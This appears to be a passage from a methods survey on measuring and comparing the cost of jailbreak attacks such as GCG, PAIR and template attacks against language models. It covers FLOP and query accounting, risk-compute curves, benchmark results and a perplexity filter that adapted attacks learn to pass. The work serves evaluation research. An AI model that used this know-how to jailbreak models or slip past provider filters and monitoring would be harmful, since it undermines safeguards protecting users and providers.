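Lower numerical precision also affects the speed of generation and scoring differently. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the bytes to read, which can nearly double the speed of generation. Scoring speeds up only if the GPU also does 8-bit arithmetic faster. L owering precision also alters the model slightly. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox that implements twelve attacks, requires users to specify the number format because it can affect how well a model resists attack.

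Wall-clock time also depends on the code. GPUs carry out operations by running programs called kernels, and a kernel that combines several operations avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Two programs with identical FLOP counts can therefore differ in speed on the same machine.

Adding GPUs reduces scoring time almost in proportion. Candidates don't depend on one another, so eight GPUs can score 64 each and finish the step in about an eighth of the time, using the same number of GPU-hours. Generating a single reply is harder to speed up because its tokens must come one after another. Splitting the weights across several GPUs lets each GPU read its share in parallel, but the GPUs must then exchange results at every layer. According to Epoch AI, the network delay from these exchanges and memory speed are what limit fast generation.

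Even the ratio between two attacks' running times depends on the hardware. An H100 does 16-bit arithmetic about 3.2 times as fast as an A100 but reads memory only about 1.6 times as fast. Moving from an A100 to an H100 would speed up GCG's scoring by up to twice as much as one-at-a-time generation, so a template attack's speed advantage over GCG could halve with no change to either attack.

### Two programs for one attack

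The clearest measurement of how much an attack's implementation matters comes from work on image classifiers. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. They wrapped each target model in code that counted forward and backward passes and stopped an attack's progress at 2,000 passes per image.

One of the attacks, APGD, repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels along the gradient and chooses its own step sizes. On one classifier, the version in a library called AdvLib ran 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes in 45.6 seconds. The version by the attack's inventors ran 668 forward and 648 backward passes in 306.1 seconds. The inventors' version made a third fewer passes but took 6.7 times as long, or about ten times as long per pass. The AdvLib version also scored slightly higher on the benchmark's measure of attack quality. On two other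 classifiers, the inventors' version took five and eight times as long as AdvLib's.

Cinà and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but their other results suggest it is batching. The benchmark looks for the smallest change to each image that fools the classifier, so images in the same batch need different limits on the size of the change. Only AdvLib's code allows this, so the other libraries presumably had to process images with different limits separately. Timings for two further attacks support this explanation. In batches of 128, BIM from the FoolBox library took 273.7 seconds and AdvLib's PDPGD took 50.7, with nearly equal numbers of passes. When the researchers ran one image at a time, BIM took 10.2 seconds and PDPGD took 12.4.

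The two APGD programs also used different losses by default, so they were not quite the same attack, and this contributed to large differences in quality on a second dataset. A runtime comparison between two attacks therefore partly measures how well each was implemented, and researchers who publish a new attack usually give it more attention than they give the baseline.

### What a runtime figure has to state

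To repeat a timing, another researcher would need to know:

- the model and number of GPUs, their memory, and whether other users shared the machine
- the number format of the weights and of the arithmetic
- the batch sizes for scoring candidates and for generating replies, and how many requests the program attacked at once
- the versions of the attack code and of the software that runs the model, including any reuse of cached results
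- the lengths of the prompts, target texts and replies
- the rule for stopping, and whether the average includes failed runs
- whether the time covers loading the model, generating test replies and calling the judge.

Many published timings can't be used to compare attacks on the same hardware. Chao and colleagues compare PAIR's average of 34 seconds per successful jailbreak with GCG's 1.8 hours. The GCG figure is for a full run on one named GPU. PAIR stopped at the first success and called its models through commercial services, whose hardware Chao and colleagues couldn't specify. PAIR was faster for someone with that GPU and access to those services, but nobody can calculate from these numbers how the two would compare on the same machine.

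Another reason to include batch size in the list is that it can change the model's replies. GPUs add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and common generation software handles texts of unequal length badly. *AdversariaLLM* reports that, with Llama 3.1 8B, a standard program's batched replies matched those it generated one at a time only 19% of the time over 256 tokens. The toolbox's own code raised this to 71%. A researcher who enlarges the batch to save time may therefore also get a somewhat different attack success rate.

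### Three meanings of "query"

A query can mean a reply requested from the target model, a candidate scored, or a step of the attack. The table gives the query counts for three runs under each definition.

| Run | Replies requested from the target | Candidates scored | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 500 steps of 512 candidates, one reply at the end | 1 | 256,000 | 500 |
| GCG, 10 steps of 128 candidates, one reply per step | 10 | 1,280 | 10 |
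| PAIR, 30 parallel conversations of 3 rounds | 90 | 0 | 3 |

Chao and colleagues mix the first two meanings of "query" when they list 10 queries per success for PAIR on Vicuna and 256,000 for GCG, and *JailbreakBench* does the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure their query budget in steps. *AdversariaLLM* defines a query as a forward pass and cites the PAIR paper for the measure, although each PAIR query produces a whole reply.

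Even researchers who count only replies can get different totals from the same run. *JailbreakBench* records a PAIR attack in which the fifth query succeeded, but the program had sent 30 because it was running 30 conversations in parallel. It reports an average of 34 queries for PAIR on Vicuna, while the original PAIR paper reports 10 per success. The benchmark's website, as pictured in the paper, listed an average of 12.8 million queries for GCG on Llama 2, although notes in the same row gave 256,000 for the attack. Dividing the queries for all 100 requests by two successes gives the larger figure, which is probably how the site calculated it.

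Query counts can also leave out work done before an attack is run. One attack in *JailbreakBench* combines a hand-written template with a random search over suffixes. It succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama 2 with an average of 25 queries, while GCG succeeded on 3% with 256,000. The average of 25 excludes the queries used to develop the template and find a good starting suffix. *JailbreakBench* reports no query count for hand-written templates or for suffixes copied from another model, because it considers it unclear how to count them. Leaving out this earlier work is reasonable when measuring what an attacker with a published template must do, but not when measuring how hard the jailbreak was to find.

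Of the three meanings, the number of replies requested matters most against a hosted model, because the provider can see and block those queries but not the scoring that an attacker does on a private copy of an open model. The provider can see and block the scoring too if the attacker does it on the hosted model, which is possible when the service returns token probabilities. The random-search attack did this with GPT-4 and needed about 1,000 queries per harmful request on average, all visible to OpenAI.

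### A success rate discounted for steps

*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, by Rohan Menon and Chih-Hong Cheng, tries to build this exposure into the success rate. Each further call to the target gives the provider another chance to notice the attack, so a success that took more calls earns less credit. For $m$ requests, the metric is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{STEP}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\left\{0,\ S_i - c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

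Here $S_i$ is 1 if the attack on request $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $K_i$ is the number of steps after the first, and $N$ is the largest number of steps allowed. The constant $c$ sets the size of the penalty, and Menon and Cheng use 0.2. With that value, a success on the first step counts as 1, one halfway to the limit as 0.95, and one at the limit as 0.8.

The test limited GCG to 250 steps and PAIR to 20. It also included PAP, which is never penalized because it rewrites a request only once, in more persuasive language. The test used the 100 requests in *JailbreakBench*, with a few excluded for PAP. Each table cell gives the ordinary ASR and then the discounted ASR, in percent.

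| Target model | GCG | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54.0 → 45.3 | 17.0 → 13.6 | 16.2 → 16.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0 → 39.0 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 25.0 → 25.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.0 → 45.1 | 60.0 → 48.0 | 60.8 → 60.8 |

PAIR's discounted scores are exactly 0.8 times its ASR on all three models. That can happen only if every successful run received the maximum penalty, as though it had needed all 20 steps. Menon and Cheng confirm that PAIR used its full budget in their experiments, although their definition has an attack end at its first success. If the runs had ended there, the discount would probably have been close to zero, because Chao and colleagues found that PAIR is most likely to succeed on its first or second query in a conversation. A success on the second of 20 steps would be discounted by 0.0005. Menon and Cheng suggest that PAIR's discount is larger because its steps take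 more compute, but their formula doesn't account for the compute used per step.

GCG also ran to its limit, but its penalties are slightly smaller than PAIR's because the paper sets $K_i$ to the step that produced the lowest-loss suffix. GCG's penalties imply that this suffix typically appeared around step 220 of 250, which does not fit the paper's remark that GCG often finds its best suffix early. An attacker would still have had to run all 250 steps to know which suffix was best.

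Dividing by each attack's own limit causes a deeper problem, because a 20-step PAIR run and a 250-step GCG run receive the same maximum penalty. If both attacks used $N = 250$, PAIR's score on Mistral would be 30.96% instead of 24.8%. Using separate limits also changes the ranking. PAIR has a higher ASR than PAP on Vicuna and Mistral but a lower discounted score, although the discounted scores on Mistral differ by less than one request in 100, so the reversal there means little. With a shared limit, PAIR would stay ahead on both models. Researchers could also raise an attack's score by raising its limit. A GCG success at step 200 loses 0.128 when the limit is 250 and 0.032 when it is 500.

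The metric also counts steps that don't expose the attacker, even though exposure is its rationale. If an attacker runs all of GCG's steps privately and sends only the finished suffix to a hosted model, the metric should not penalize GCG for those steps.

The concern behind the metric is still sound, because FLOPs don't measure the risk of detection, and an attack that needs 200 visible attempts is less useful against a monitored service than one that needs two. Menon and Cheng also recommend printing the discounted score next to the ordinary ASR, so readers lose no information. But the penalty isn't based on any real monitoring system, and the paper leaves the effectiveness of detection to later work. If a provider had an independent 1% chance of catching each harmful request, an attacker could send 20 requests undetected 82% of the time, but 250 only 8% of the time. A penalty capped at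 a fifth cannot reflect that difference. Until someone measures detection rates, the average number of replies requested is easier to interpret than a discounted percentage.

### Which measure for which question

Someone planning a safety evaluation needs to know the total GPU-hours for the test set, including failed runs and the judge, plus any fees for commercial models. At the rates Ehghaghi and colleagues report, testing one model with GCG over their ten random seeds takes 30 to 100 GPU-hours, compared with five to ten for a template attack. Batching many requests reduces the GPU-hours needed, so time per request in a large batch is the right figure for this estimate.

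An attacker's waiting time runs from the start of an attack on a single request to its first success, on hardware the attacker could plausibly have. GPU-hours don't measure this, because adding hardware shortens the wait without reducing the total compute. Spread over eight A100s, the 1.8-hour GCG run would take about 14 minutes at best and still use 1.8 GPU-hours.

A query count used to measure exposure to detection should include every reply requested from the hosted model, including unhelpful replies and those requested in parallel. By this measure, GCG can need the fewest queries of the iterative attacks, because a suffix optimised on an open model needs only one request to the hosted one. However, it succeeds less often. *JailbreakBench* reports that GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% to GPT-4. PAIR, which attacked those models directly, reached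 71% on GPT-3.5 with an average of 30 queries and 34% on GPT-4 with an average of 51.

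## Reporting success as a function of budget

An attack's success rate rises with its budget, whether researchers measure that budget in FLOPs, seconds or replies. A success rate reported at one budget is therefore a single point on a curve. The curves for two attacks can cross, so a comparison at equal budgets can favour one attack at a small budget and the other at a larger one.

Two invented attacks show how this happens. Suppose an attack's success rate depends on the compute $C$ allowed per request as

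$$\mathrm{ASR}(C) = A\left(1 - e^{-C/C_0}\right)$$

where $A$ is the rate at which the curve levels off and $C_0$ sets how much compute it takes to get there. The quick attack has $A = 0.5$ and $C_0 = 10$, in arbitrary units. The slow attack has $A = 0.9$ and $C_0 = 100$. With 20 units per request, the quick attack leads by 43% to 16%. With 200 units, the slow attack leads by 78% to 50%. The curves cross near 81 units.

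The ranking of real attacks can also reverse as the budget grows. He et al. compared Best-of-N sampling with TAP, in which an attacker model grows a tree of rewritten prompts and prunes the weak branches. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% when each attack could request five replies from the target, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% at 100 replies. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that unfold over a conversation, capped every method at ten interactions and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Some methods depended on a larger budget much more than others, so part of the gap between their uncapped success rates came from differences in how much they searched.

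### Summarising a curve

Ehghaghi and colleagues call a plot of ASR against compute a risk-compute curve. Readers can read any summary they need off the full curve, but papers also need numbers for tables. The table below applies four common summaries to the invented attacks. For the last two rows, each run stops at its first success.

| Summary | Quick attack | Slow attack |
|---|---|---|
| ASR at 20 units | 43% | 16% |
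| ASR at 200 units | 50% | 78% |
| Compute to reach 40% | 16 | 59 |
| Compute to reach 49% | 39 | 79 |
| Compute to reach 50% | never | 81 |
| Mean ASR over budgets from 0 to 100 | 45.0% | 33.1% |
| Mean ASR over budgets from 0 to 200 | 47.5% | 51.1% |
| Successes per 100 units spent, limit 20 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Successes per 100 units spent, limit 200 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

ASR at a fixed budget is the height of the success curve at that budget. A developer who can guess an attacker's compute budget can use this value to estimate the share of requests on which the attacker would succeed.

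Compute to reach a chosen risk turns the question round. One fixes a success rate $\rho$ and finds the smallest budget at which the attack reaches it:

$$C_\rho = \min\{C : \mathrm{ASR}(C) \ge \rho\}$$

In *COCO*, a guide to benchmarking optimisation algorithms, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) describe the two approaches as a vertical cut (fixed budget) and a horizontal cut (fixed target) through the same graph. They prefer the horizontal cut because it supports statements such as "seven times faster", whereas halving an algorithm's error has no fixed meaning. That argument is weaker for jailbreaks, because a success rate is a proportion of requests and is easy to interpret. The horizontal cut also depends heavily on the threshold. The quick attack needs half as much compute as the slow one to reach 49%, but never reaches 50%.

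The area under the curve avoids choosing one budget. Dividing it by the largest budget $B$ gives the mean success rate over all budgets up to $B$:

$$\frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \mathrm{ASR}(C)\,dC$$

The ranking then depends on the choice of $B$. The quick attack has the higher mean up to 100 units, but the slow attack has the higher mean up to 200. The ranking also depends on the scale of the axis. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 200 units, which gives small budgets more weight, the quick attack has the higher mean, at 33% versus 22%. Papers that report an area should therefore state its limits and scale alongside it.

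*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports the area under the curve of success rate against number of plans for attacks on AI agents that can operate software tools. The attacker tries up to ten plans for each harmful task, and the success rates after one plan, after two, and so on to the last are added up. The sum, called restricted mean jailbreak discovery, distinguishes between models that end with similar success rates but are jailbroken at different speeds. Plans are an uneven unit of budget, though, because each can take anywhere from one to ten turns.

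He and colleagues report the average number of replies requested per run, counting a failed run as 100, which is enough to compute the same sum. If that average is $\bar{c}$ and the limit is $B$, the mean of the success rates at budgets $1, 2, \dots, B$ is $(B - \bar{c} + \mathrm{ASR}(B))/B$. TAP averages 16.2 replies and Best-of-N 27.4, so the means are 84.7% and 73.6%. TAP has the larger area even though Best-of-N has the higher success rate at the limit.

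Successes per second divides the number of successful attacks by the time spent on all attempts. It suits someone who wants many working attacks, for example to train a model against them, and doesn't mind which requests they come from. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate a shortcut that skips the backward pass and predicts the gradient from the model's internal state. In one test, the attack makes a single change to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and not to the tokens themselves. On Qwen3-4B, the shortcut made attempts about 12 times as fast but lowered ASR from 12.6% to 6.8%, so the rate rose from 0.65 to 4.11 successes per second.

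That timing covers only the change to the embeddings. The attacker still has to generate and check each reply, and the shortcut needs about 15 attempts per success, compared with eight for the exact gradient. If generating and checking a reply takes more than about 0.19 seconds, the exact gradient gives more successes per second. Large batches can bring the time per reply below that, but generating replies one at a time usually takes longer. Training the predictor also took 159 to 260 seconds in one configuration. Ciosek and colleagues calculate that the time saved makes up for this only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked requests, several times the 320 in their HarmBench test set.

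The same shortcut gave 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second when used inside GCG, with little change in ASR. At GCG's 2023 settings, the backward pass takes under 1% of the FLOPs, so removing it can hardly explain the speedup. The gain probably comes from scoring far fewer candidates per step.

Measuring successes per unit of compute also favors giving up early. The quick attack's rate is six times as high with a limit of 20 as with a limit of 200, because the longer runs spend most of their compute on requests the attack will never break. A high rate is of little use to an attacker who cares about one particular request.

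Some researchers adjust the success rate itself for the compute an attack uses. The ranking can then depend on the constant that sets the size of the adjustment, much as it can depend on the choice of budget, but the constant's effect is harder to see. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* uses a step penalty with a constant of 0.2, which ranks PAIR behind PAP on Mistral-7B. PAIR would rank ahead with any constant below 0.194.

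### Runs that end without a success

When a run reaches its limit and fails, researchers know how much compute it used but not how much it would have needed to succeed. Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeed after 10 units of compute each and the other 80 stop at 100 units. The average is 10 units over successful runs and 82 over all runs. The total is 8,200 units, or 410 per success.

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The average of 82 predicts how much compute it would take to test another 100 requests. The 410 is the compute needed per working attack when failed attempts are counted. The 10 covers only the requests that were easily jailbroken, and it would stay at 10 even if the attack failed on 99% of requests.

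He and colleagues report the average number of replies over all runs, which can make a weak attack look efficient. On gpt-oss-120b, Best-of-N averaged 60.9 replies and GPTFuzzer, which mutates prompts from a pool, averaged 88.7. But Best-of-N succeeded on 71.0% of requests and GPTFuzzer on only 15.5%, so Best-of-N used about 86 replies per success and GPTFuzzer about 572. Rainbow Teaming never succeeded on that model and averaged exactly 100 replies.

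Hansen and colleagues use total spending per success. If $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, it equals

$$\bar{C}_{\text{success}} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\bar{C}_{\text{failure}}$$

where the two averages are over successful and failed runs. In the example this is $10 + 4 \times 100 = 410$. Hansen and colleagues interpret it as the expected cost of restarting an algorithm until it works. For jailbreaks, that reading requires every run to have the same chance of success. If the 80 failed requests are simply harder, restarting may never break them, and 410 is only the price per success across the whole set.

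Compute per success also depends on when failed runs stop. With a limit of 20 units instead of 100, the same 20 runs would succeed and compute per success would drop from 410 units to 90, with no change to the attack. Hansen and colleagues warn that the figure is likely to be too pessimistic when a benchmark imposes the limit and fewer than half of runs succeed. Researchers should state the limit and why they chose it.

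Runs sometimes stop at different points, for example because a machine's time ran out. Statisticians call a run cut off in this way right-censored, because any success would have come after observation ended. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool from medical statistics, uses each run for as long as it lasted. Suppose that of ten runs, two succeed at 10 units, four stop at 20 when the machine's time runs out, two succeed at 50 and two fail at 100. The plain success rate is 40%. The estimator starts from the 80% of runs that had not succeeded by 10 units. Half of the four runs still going at 50 units succeeded, so it halves the 80% to 40%, giving an estimated success rate of 60%.

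Talokar and colleagues draw their curves this way. Their failed attacks all stop after the same number of plans, so the estimator gives the same result as simple counting. The estimator would make more difference on a FLOP axis, because ten steps on a long request use more FLOPs than ten on a short one. It assumes that the runs that stopped early would have turned out like the others. If a program runs out of memory mainly on long, difficult requests, the estimated success rate will be too high.

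### Ten models and three attacks

In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues published risk-compute curves for GCG, PAIR and a template attack called JailBroken. They ran each attack on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, with ten random seeds. Each run had at most ten steps and stopped at the first reply that the judge labelled unsafe. JailBroken draws at random from a pool of wrappers that includes the bare request.

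Nine of the ten models were attacked directly, and the tenth was tested only with suffixes from a smaller model. The table shows the JailbreakBench results for the nine. It gives the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of FLOPs, with the ASR after ten steps in brackets.

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 60.0 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.0 (100%) |
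| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | not reached (34%) | not reached (40%) | 51.8 (51%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 482.9 (58%) | 88.6 (74%) | 37.1 (73%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 494.1 (58%) | 83.4 (78%) | 27.3 (88%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 (98%) | 18.2 (99%) | 8.5 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 196.6 (79%) | 36.7 (96%) | 14.9 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 482.0 (67%) | 48.3 (94%) | 23.2 (93%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (28%) | 37.6 (96%) | 24.2 (83%) |
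| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 233.3 (63%) | 59.1 (74%) | 29.4 (84%) |

The models rank in almost the same order on HarmBench, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 for every attack and measure. Some JailbreakBench requests come from HarmBench, so the two sets are not independent checks.

The ten-step limit affects GCG most. GCG starts from a suffix of 20 exclamation marks and tests it unchanged in the first step, so the suffix tested in the tenth step has at most nine tokens changed. An ordinary run lasts hundreds of steps. "Not reached" in the table therefore means that GCG did not reach 50% within ten steps. It is weak evidence of whether Qwen3 4B would withstand an ordinary GCG run.

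The horizontal axis of the curves shows the average compute used per request, including runs that stopped early, rather than the compute limit for each run. In the invented example, the quick attack with a limit of 200 units uses 105 on average and the slow attack uses 98. Plotted against average compute, their curves cross at 58 units instead of 81. Similarly, GCG's average compute on Qwen2.5 7B had reached 482 trillion FLOPs by the time half the runs had succeeded, and the runs still going had each used more than that. An attacker who stopped every run at 482 trillion FLOPs would succeed on fewer than half of the requests. Average compute is the right quantity for estimating the total compute for a large test, but an attacker working on a single request needs to know the limit.

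Ehghaghi and colleagues also report average efficiency, in units of risk per trillion FLOPs. It can't be the mean height of the curve, because that would be a percentage. For every attack in the table that reached 50% risk, average efficiency is within 20% of 0.5 divided by the compute needed to reach 50%. For example, the two numbers are 0.0231 and 0.0216 for the template attack on Qwen2.5 7B. The measure therefore adds information mainly where an attack fell short of 50%. On HarmBench, neither GCG nor PAIR reached that level against the SFT version of Tulu 3, but PAIR was seven times as efficient. A PAIR step takes roughly a tenth of the FLOPs of a GCG step on a model of this size, and this difference could account for the whole gap.

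Another weakness of PAIR's results is that the judge receives the attacker's latest prompt and the reply, but not the original request, so an attack can count as a success after drifting off the subject. In the paper's worked example, the original request was about downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth step, the attacker model's prompt was about how to share open-source software, and the judge marked the target's ordinary answer as unsafe. Nobody has counted how many of PAIR's successes are off-topic in this way.

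### What the curves showed

The four versions of Tulu 3 are successive training stages of one model. The base version has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example replies, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks where a program can check the answer. The model was hardest to break after SFT, and later training undid part of the gain. Under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose from 9.0 trillion FLOPs for the base version to 51.8 trillion after SFT, then fell to 37.1 trillion after DPO and 27.3 trillion after RLVR.

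Success rates at ten steps show the same order, so this finding doesn't depend on measuring compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference data covers too few attacks and that rewards for correct answers crowd out refusals, but they did not test either explanation. They also call it notable that GCG needed 11 trillion more FLOPs to reach 50% success on the RLVR version than on the DPO version, but the difference is too small to support that, given 95% confidence intervals of ±20 and ±24 trillion.

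The study concludes that larger models resist GCG far better but remain almost as open to templates. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rises twentyfold for GCG and less than threefold for the template attack, and HarmBench gives nearly the same ratios. Most of this contrast comes from the compute used per step. With 100 tokens of request and suffix and 500 tokens of judge input, a GCG step takes about nine times as many FLOPs on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the half-billion one. A template step takes only 1.4 times as many, because most of the computation is in the judge, whose size stays the same. Dividing by these factors suggests that the number of steps needed to reach 50% risk rises by a factor of about 2.2 for GCG and 2.0 for templates.

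After ten steps, GCG's success rate falls from 98% to 67% as the model grows, while the template attack's falls only from 100% to 93%. A larger model size seems to protect more against GCG than against the template attack, at least in short runs, but comparing twentyfold with threefold exaggerates the difference.

SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. On JailbreakBench, GCG's ASR rose from 28% against the original model to 63% against SafeRL, while the template attack's ASR barely changed. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the safety training used attacks written in natural language, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training. That would explain why the training did not help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. Against PAIR on HarmBench, the original model is harder to break at small budgets and SafeRL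 is harder to break at larger ones, so a test at a single budget could have made either version look safer.

For the transfer test, Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on Qwen2.5 0.5B and tried them on Qwen3 8B. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate rose for a few steps and then flattened, which they take as evidence that more compute would not raise it further. Ten steps are too few to establish that. In Zou and colleagues' much longer run, success on other models kept rising through the first half.

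The transfer result also shows how an efficiency ratio can mislead. On JailbreakBench, transfer has a better average efficiency (0.0018) than GCG run directly on Qwen2.5 7B (0.0011), even though transfer succeeded on only 6% of requests and the direct attack succeeded on 67%. Transfer scores better because optimising on a tiny model takes very little compute.

The last set of curves splits the requests by type of harm. For the safety-trained Qwen3 4B under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% risk on HarmBench varied about fivefold, from cybercrime (lowest) to harassment and bullying (highest). On JailbreakBench it varied about threefold, from privacy to expert advice. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training data covers some harms much better than others, and cite a study that found such imbalances in fine-tuning datasets, but they did not examine this model's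 training data. They also describe misinformation on HarmBench inconsistently, listing it in the main text among the categories where safety training helped most and in a figure caption among those where the training made the attack more efficient.

These category figures rest on few requests. JailbreakBench has 100 requests in ten categories of ten, so an attack reaches 50% in a category with five successes. Running ten seeds reduces the noise from random choices in the attack, but it can't show whether another ten privacy requests would have been equally easy to break.

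## What must be held fixed in a fair comparison

Two attacks can use the same number of FLOPs and still face different tasks. One may be allowed to append gibberish while the other must write readable English, or one may start from an already optimised suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity (conceptual coherence) and do so accurately (measurement validity). Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Matching FLOPs does not correct for a difference in what the attacks may do, just as adding patients would not fix that trial.

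To define attack success rate, a researcher has to state what counts as success, which harmful requests the result should apply to, and what access and resources the attacker has. A FLOP budget specifies only part of the attacker's access and resources. The requests also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests labelled as prohibited political activity in one published test set. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

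### What the attacker may submit

Attacks differ in how much text they add. In the experiments of Boreiko and colleagues, GCG optimised 20 tokens and BEAST added 40. PRS, a random search that wraps the request in a hand-written template, optimised 25. AutoDAN, which evolves a passage of text by mutation and recombination, had no length limit. Each extra position multiplies the number of possible suffixes by the size of the vocabulary, but it also increases the compute needed to score each candidate. A comparison at equal FLOPs should therefore set a maximum length or give results at several lengths.

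Attacks also differ in how strange their text looks. A GCG suffix usually resembles random fragments of words and code, which a provider could filter out. The lookup filter that Boreiko and colleagues designed turns this into a rule that applies equally to every attack. It uses counts of each pair of neighbouring tokens, or bigram, in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. These counts give the probability $P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})$ that one token follows another. The perplexity of eight consecutive tokens is then

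$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

If every token in the window had a 1-in-1,000 chance of following the one before it, the perplexity would be 1,000. The filter rejects a prompt if any window's perplexity reaches 38,276. In ordinary text, 99.9% of windows fall below this threshold. The same rule applies whichever model is attacked. The attacker is also limited to a single chat message and cannot remove the system prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model.

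The researchers ran five attacks on 300 HarmBench requests against ten models. They tested each attack in its original form and in a version adapted to produce only text that passes the filter. The table gives average ASR in percent.

| Attack | Original, no filter | Original, with filter | Adapted, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 |
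| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

(The paper prints 9% for unadapted GCG with the filter, but its ten per-model figures average 0.9%.)

Filtering the original attacks would move PRS from first place to last and put AutoDAN first. Adapting them to the filter restores the original order. Someone who tested only the unadapted versions would have concluded that readable attacks are stronger, but PRS and GCG had never needed to avoid rare bigrams. These rankings use averages, and there are some differences between models. On Gemma-2-2B, adapted AutoDAN reached 50% and adapted GCG 30%.

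The constraint also raised the compute needed. In the 50-request test on Llama 2 7B described earlier, PRS succeeded on 90% of requests without a filter, using a median of $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. The bigram filter lowered its ASR to 62% and raised the median by half. Boreiko and colleagues plot ASR against total FLOPs for all five attacks, and PRS does best on both measures. But they kept each attack's own stopping rule, so the final success rates in the table do not come from equal budgets.

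Unnatural text can pass the filter. The median bigram perplexity of adapted PRS prompts on Llama 2 7B was 36,045, just under the limit. With a stricter threshold that 95% of ordinary text passes, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% attack success rate on that model. The filter also depends on the text used to build it, which is mostly English. It rejected 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English but 69% in Finnish.

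The quality of each adaptation matters as well. Boreiko and colleagues tried several versions of every attack, and their early versions of PRS were weak until they discussed the problem with its inventors. An attack that does badly under a new constraint may only need a better adaptation.

### Work done before the attack

Like the query count discussed earlier, the FLOP count for PRS leaves out the work of preparing its template and starting suffix. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that their accounting would assign zero FLOPs to a lookup table of ready-made jailbreaks, and that it misses some of the compute behind PRS and AutoDAN for the same reason.

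One pair of runs in the paper suggests how much compute a prepared starting text can save. An original PRS run on Llama 2 7B took $10^{14}$ FLOPs, enough to process only about 7,000 tokens, while the adapted version took $6 \times 10^{15}$, 60 times as many. The adapted version's filter makes the search harder, but it also forces the program to scramble any part of the prepared text that fails it. Two runs can't separate these effects, but the original suffix must have been close to working already, because 7,000 tokens is very little for a search.

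Researchers can charge for preparation by spreading it over the requests that benefit from it. If preparation takes $F$ FLOPs, each attack then takes $c$, and the attacker has $n$ requests, the compute per request is

$$C = \frac{F}{n} + c$$

Trained suffix generators such as AmpleGCG show why $n$ matters. Suppose building such a generator requires 300 full GCG runs to collect examples, at $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs each, and using it takes $10^{15}$ FLOPs per request. Ignoring the training itself, preparation takes $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. With preparation included, the generator uses about three times as much compute per request as GCG over 100 test requests, but about 3% as much over 10,000. Their total compute is equal at just over 300 requests.

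No single value of $n$ suits every reader, so a paper should report $F$ and $c$ separately. If nobody recorded $F$, as with most hand-written templates, reporting it as "unknown" is more informative than reporting it as zero.

Boreiko and colleagues argue that ready-made prompts have limited value because developers are likely to patch newer models against them. This argument is reasonable for hosted services but weaker for open models, since a developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

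Preparation can also distort the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues define a jailbreaking method as a procedure that takes a model, a set of requests and a judge, and produces ways of modifying prompts. All three may differ from those in the final test, so a paper should name them. If the requests used in preparation include the test requests, the result is weak evidence of how the attack would do on new ones.

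### Correct code

An attack can also look weak because of a bug. *AdversariaLLM* reports that correcting errors in existing attack code raised GCG's ASR by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and algorithm.

Many of the errors concern tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens. GCG edits the token sequence directly, but a chat service accepts only text and splits it again, which can produce different tokens from those the attack optimised. For example, if one token is "un" and the next is "happy", the tokeniser may merge them into a single "unhappy" token, giving the model a sequence that the attack never scored.

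Earlier programs checked whether typed text could produce a token sequence by converting only the suffix to text and back. That misses merges at the boundary between the suffix and the request or the chat formatting. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 prompts, this caught 2% more impossible sequences than the older check and affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the prompts that had passed the older check were impossible to produce by typing text.

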